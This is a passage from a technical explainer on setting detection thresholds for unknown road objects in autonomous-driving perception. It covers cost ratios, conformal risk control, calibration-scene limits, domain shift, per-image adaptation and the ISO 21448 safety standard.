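Rare false alarms also take a lot of driving to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms in N hours, its true rate is below about 3/N per hour with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours would therefore take about 3,000 hours of driving with no false alarms.

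### The cost of a missed object

A cost ratio takes both kinds of error into account. If a missed object costs c times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is the one with the lowest value of

false alarms + c × missed objects

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile when c exceeds the number of extra false alarms divided by the number of extra objects found. Going from 0.7 to 0.6 adds 192 false alarms and finds 266 more objects, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 192/266, or about 0.7, times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows the same calculation for the rest of the entropy-trained sweep, without the meta classifier.

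| Change in t | Extra false alarms | Extra objects found | Worthwhile once a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.6 | 192 | 266 | 0.7 false alarms |
| 0.6 to 0.5 | 888 | 198 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 2,820 | 126 | 22 |
| 0.4 to 0.3 | 4,033 | 98 | 41 |
| 0.3 to 0.2 | 8,932 | 64 | 140 |
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 4,967 | 28 | 177 |

The engineers don't need to agree on an exact ratio. For the retrained network, the best threshold is t = 0.5 at any ratio between 4.5 and 22, and t = 0.3 at any ratio between 41 and 140. These ranges apply only to that network. At a ratio of 10, the original network's best threshold is 0.4 instead of 0.5.

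The test set also has about 1.4 unknown objects per image, far more than a normal road. If cars met one per 1,000 images, misses would be about 1,400 times rarer while false alarms stayed as frequent, and each ratio in the table would have to rise by the same factor. Choosing t = 0.5 over 0.6 would then make sense only if a miss were more than about 6,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be reasonable if a false alarm causes a slight slowdown and a miss can cause a crash, but a ratio taken directly from LostAndFound would be far too low.

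Counting segments can also obscure how much of the road is wrongly marked. With the meta classifier, the same calculation selects t = 0.1 for every ratio above 0.7, even though the mask then wrongly covers 2.7% of the road. A calculation that included the marked area would probably favour a higher threshold.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, apply the cost ratio to each detection separately. Suppose a detection is real with probability p. Keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p, the chance of a false alarm, while discarding it has an expected cost of cp. Keeping it is therefore cheaper when

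p ≥ 1 / (1 + c)

The system keeps any detection with a probability of at least 0.2 at a ratio of 4, or at least 0.01 at a ratio of 99. Taylor and colleagues designed this rule for known objects such as cars and pedestrians, and estimated this probability with a model fitted to 21,831 labelled frames.

The rule could also set the meta classifier's cut-off, since the classifier already gives each segment a probability of being a real object. These probabilities would have to be accurate, so that about one in five segments given a probability of 0.2 is real. A classifier fitted on LostAndFound would probably overestimate them on normal roads, where a much smaller share of segments are real objects.

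### A bound on average misses

The third rule starts from a tolerable share of misses, α, and finds a threshold that keeps the expected share at or below α. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for this. It needs a calibration set of labelled images not used in training.

For an OOD mask, the loss L(t) of an image can be the share of its OOD pixels that the mask leaves out at threshold t. Let R(t) be the average loss over n calibration images, and let B be the largest possible loss, here 1. The method chooses the highest t for which

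(n × R(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration images and a target of 5%, the average loss on those images must be at most 4/99, or 4.04%. The gap between 4.04% and 5% allows for the limited size of the calibration set.

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent images from the same source meet this condition.

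To prove the bound, suppose the new image's loss were known, and the threshold were the highest at which the average loss over all n + 1 images was at most α. Under exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most α. In practice, the new image's loss is unknown, so the method substitutes the worst possible value, B. The resulting threshold is the same or lower, and lowering the threshold cannot increase the share of missed pixels, so the expected loss is still at most α.

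Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images of polyps, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. The target for the share of missed pixels was 10%, and the average over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%.

The bound applies to an average, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular object will be detected. A detector could meet a 5% target by missing one object in 20 completely and marking every pixel of the others. It could also fail consistently on one kind of case. Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026), in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, found such a failure when calibrating warnings about errors in outlines of skin and breast lesions. A single threshold met its overall target of 20% but missed 32% of the errors far from the outline in skin images and 36% in ultrasound images. Separate thresholds for pixels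 near the outline and far from it reduced these to 19% and 21%, but marked more of each image.

If a road image contains a large crate nearby and a small tyre far ahead, the crate accounts for almost all of the OOD pixels. A detector could miss the tyre in every such image and still meet the target.

A low limit on misses can also require a very large mask. *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks* (Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert, 2026) applied the standard method to heart scans. For the right ventricle, the relative size of the marked region rose from 1.04 at a target of 20% to 2.4 at 10% and 19.9 at 5%. On LostAndFound, a 5% limit would allow about 83 missed objects. The entropy-trained network misses 99 at t = 0.1, where it produces 18 false segments per image, so meeting the limit would require a threshold below 0.1, even without any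 allowance for the size of the calibration set.

### Why false segments are harder to bound

Lowering t never shrinks the mask, so it cannot increase the share of missed OOD pixels. Under the one-pixel rule, it cannot increase the number of missed objects either. Under SegmentMeIfYouCan's stricter rule, lowering t can cause a detected object to be missed again, because a segment that spreads across the road matches the object less closely.

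The number of false segments can go up or down as the threshold t falls. Suppose three patches of road have peak entropies of 0.6, and the road between them has an entropy of 0.4. They form three false segments at t = 0.5 and one at t = 0.35. If lowering t further makes that segment touch a crate, it no longer counts as false. At t = 0, the mask is a single segment covering the whole image, so an image with an unknown object has no false segments.

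In the entropy-trained sweep, the count still rises each time the threshold t drops, but it rises by only 29% from t = 0.2 to t = 0.1, probably in part because segments merge.

Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever target is set for it. They therefore replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. For false alarms, a higher threshold is more cautious, so the replacement for t = 0.35 would be the largest number of false segments at any threshold from 0.35 upwards, which is three in the example. The method also requires a maximum loss, so the engineers would have to cap the number of segments counted per image.

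A simpler solution uses ordinary driving data. In an image without unknown objects, any marked pixel is a false alarm, and lowering the threshold can't remove it. Engineers could therefore use the method to bound the share of such images that contain at least one false alarm. They could calculate a second threshold to bound the misses, but there may be no threshold that meets both limits, for example if the limit on misses requires t ≤ 0.1 and the limit on false alarms requires t ≥ 0.7.

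### Thirteen scenes in LostAndFound

Even if a detector misses nothing in the calibration set, the left side of the formula is still 1/(n + 1), so n must be at least 19 for a 5% target. Gaillochet and colleagues give the general minimum as B/α − 1 and used 20 images in their experiments.

Chan and colleagues report in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that the 1,203 images in LostAndFound's test set come from only 13 scenes. Treating the images as independent would reduce the allowance for sample size to less than 0.1 percentage points, even though the detector has been tested in only 13 places.

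Each scene should count as one calibration unit if the bound is to cover a new street. Engineers could average the loss over each scene's frames, which would give 13 values. Even if all 13 were zero, the lowest target the method could meet would be 1/14, or 7.1%. At a target of 5%, it would fall back on the lowest threshold and mark every pixel. A 10% target would be possible only if the average loss over the 13 scenes were at most 3.1%.

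These limits apply to the expected loss, which also averages over the possible calibration sets. A manufacturer may want more confidence in the particular set it collected. If the detector finds every object in 13 independent scenes, the true share of scenes in which it misses something could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 scenes without a miss.

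RoadObstacle21 has only eight scenes. RoadAnomaly21 has 100, which would be enough for a 5% target, but its photographs come from the web rather than from the car's own camera, and its labels are hidden.

### Objects missing from the calibration set

Even with more scenes, engineers would still have to choose which objects to put in them. Exchangeability requires the objects that cars meet later to come from the same distribution as those in the calibration set. Engineers can place pallets, tyres and toys on a hundred streets, but the results may not apply to a mattress or a horse. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets, with 31 kinds of obstacle on the road track, are far too small to represent every type of anomaly.

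Suppose a detector misses 5% of objects of the kinds used for calibration, but 10% of the objects on real roads are of other kinds, and it misses all of those. Its overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. The calibration data cannot show how common those other kinds are or how often the detector misses them.

Taylor and colleagues explain that when the calibration and test distributions differ, the bound loosens by an amount that depends on the total variation distance between them. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Nobody can calculate it for unknown objects, because that would require knowing how often each kind appears.

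A calibration set can show that a threshold is too high to detect pallets and tyres, and a detector that misses those is unlikely to be safe. No road study seems to have published a guaranteed bound on missed unknown objects, and any such bound would hold only for objects like those in its calibration set.

### The same threshold on different roads

Domain shift can change the scores of both known and unknown pixels. Entropy on the road may rise when the asphalt is unfamiliar, which adds false alarms. A dark object may look more like the surrounding road at night, and its entropy may fall. Engineers can detect the first change with ordinary recordings from the new area, but measuring the second requires labelled unknown objects from there.

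*SegmentMeIfYouCan* tested the same entropy-trained detector on several datasets, and its FPR95 varied between them by a factor of almost 50.

| Dataset | Share of image area labelled as known | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 39% | 0.8% |
| LostAndFound without people and bicycles | 15% | 9.7% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 81% | 37.7% |

Domain shift explains only part of this. The last two datasets use images from the same recordings, but Fishyscapes evaluates the background as well as the road. A detector that looks adequate on the road can therefore be unusable on the full image. The table probably also understates how hard it is to use one threshold for all datasets, because FPR95 uses a separate threshold for each. With a single threshold, the share of unknown objects caught would also vary between datasets.

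Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, studied the effect of rejecting the least typical pixels on new roads. They took three networks trained on Cityscapes and measured the Mahalanobis distance between each pixel's output and the typical output for its predicted class. They rejected pixels beyond a threshold distance, giving them no label. They defined risk as 1 minus IoU for the remaining pixels, and coverage as the share of labelled pixels that remain.

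The team set an example requirement of at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage. The table shows how much coverage each network kept at 15% risk.

| Test data | PSPNet | DeepLabv3+, MobileNet | DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation, Germany | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation, Germany | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, USA | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
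| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

On the American and Israeli images, the networks had to reject almost every pixel to reach 15% risk. The best network would have needed a risk limit of 28.6% to keep half of the pixels in the American images. In several tests, making the threshold stricter increased PSPNet's risk because it removed correct labels rather than wrong ones.

These results concern mistakes on known classes, so they don't show how many unknown objects a detector would miss. The datasets also differ in their cameras and labelling rules, and Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair to the networks. However, they made the test easier by adapting the range of thresholds to each image, which they say is not feasible while driving.

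Taylor and colleagues tested how a calibrated threshold performs on known objects when conditions change. They used conformal risk control to limit the expected share of missed objects to 20%. On American driving images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Recalibrating for night restored the limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. On a smaller set of bad-weather images, separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses at about 19%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single threshold for all four missed 25% of objects in fog.

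Separate thresholds work only if the car can identify the conditions it is in, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably distinguish fog from the other conditions. Each threshold also needs its own calibration set. Collecting these sets is manageable for cars and pedestrians, which appear in almost every recording, but would be much harder for unknown objects in fog, snow and darkness.

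Paul and colleagues found that thresholds set on one collection of skin images produced errors above their targets on another. Recalibrating on only 100 images from the new collection brought the average errors back below the targets. A road system would need a similar number of independent local scenes containing unknown objects.

### Adapting to each image

Another option is to adjust the system to each image as it arrives. In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) developed a way to do this without labels from the new roads. They had found that adding smog to an image raised the OOD scores of known pixels, so detectors such as PEBAL flagged a change in conditions as an unknown object.

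ATTA first adjusts the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using averages and standard deviations stored during training. It compares the image's statistics with the stored ones to estimate the probability that the image comes from an unfamiliar domain. If the probability is 0.7, for example, the network weights the image's statistics at 70% and the stored ones at 30%. Gao and colleagues mix the two sets because completely replacing the stored values can make detection worse on familiar roads.

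ATTA then fits two bell curves to the image's OOD scores. The curve with the lower mean should represent known pixels, and the other unknown ones. The threshold for that image is the point where the curves cross. ATTA gives provisional labels to pixels that score well above or below the threshold and briefly retrains the network on them. It then restores the network's original weights for the next image.

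Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.1 for known pixels and 0.6 for unknown pixels and a standard deviation of 0.1 for both, and 1% of pixels are unknown. The two distributions, each scaled by its share of the pixels, cross at 0.44, and a threshold there wrongly marks about 0.03% of known pixels as unknown. If fog raises every score by 0.2, the same threshold would wrongly mark about 8% of them. Moving the threshold to the new crossing point, 0.64, brings the share back to 0.03%.

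The approach depends on the scores forming two distinct groups. In an image without unknown objects, the fit may separate clear road from uncertain borders and treat the borders as unknown. A small obstacle may also cover too few pixels to form a separate group. Gao and colleagues report consistent improvements for several existing detectors, especially under severe domain shift, but the method gives no bound on misses. Since it restarts from the same weights for every image, engineers could in principle calibrate its output with conformal risk control, subject to the same limits on scenes and objects.

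Adapting the threshold alone may help little when conditions are stable. *AutoThreshold* (2026) predicts a threshold for each image and blends it with a fixed one. On 289 images from the KITTI Road dataset, it reached a Dice score (the same as F1) of 0.9072, versus 0.9067 for a single well-chosen threshold. The task was to outline the road, a known class with many pixels in every image, so the result is only indirect evidence about unknown objects.

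### What ISO 21448 asks for

Manufacturers also have to justify their choice of threshold. The relevant international standard is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. ISO (2022) defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These insufficiencies can lie in how a function was specified as well as in how it performs. A camera system that works exactly as designed but overlooks a crate would have such an insufficiency.

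According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the main requirement of ISO's *Road vehicles* standard is that developers show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown, unsafe ones. The standard's table of contents lists a separate clause on evaluating the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. Its 2019 forerunner, also titled *Road vehicles*, includes a worked example of defining and validating an acceptable false-alarm rate for automatic emergency braking, so a false-alarm budget has a precedent in the industry.

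ISO describes the standard as a general argument framework with guidance, so developers have to justify a specific miss rate themselves. They could multiply the share of unknown objects the detector misses by how often cars meet such objects. If a car meets one unknown object in its lane per 1,000 hours and the detector misses 5% of them, it would miss one every 20,000 hours on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a miss leads to a crash and whether other sensors would detect the object.

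The guidance also covers the period after a vehicle goes into service, when a fleet could supply data from far more streets than any test set. This would help most with the false-alarm budget, because engineers can review every alarm. Missed objects are harder to collect. Taylor and colleagues point out that a miss produces no record while the car is driving.
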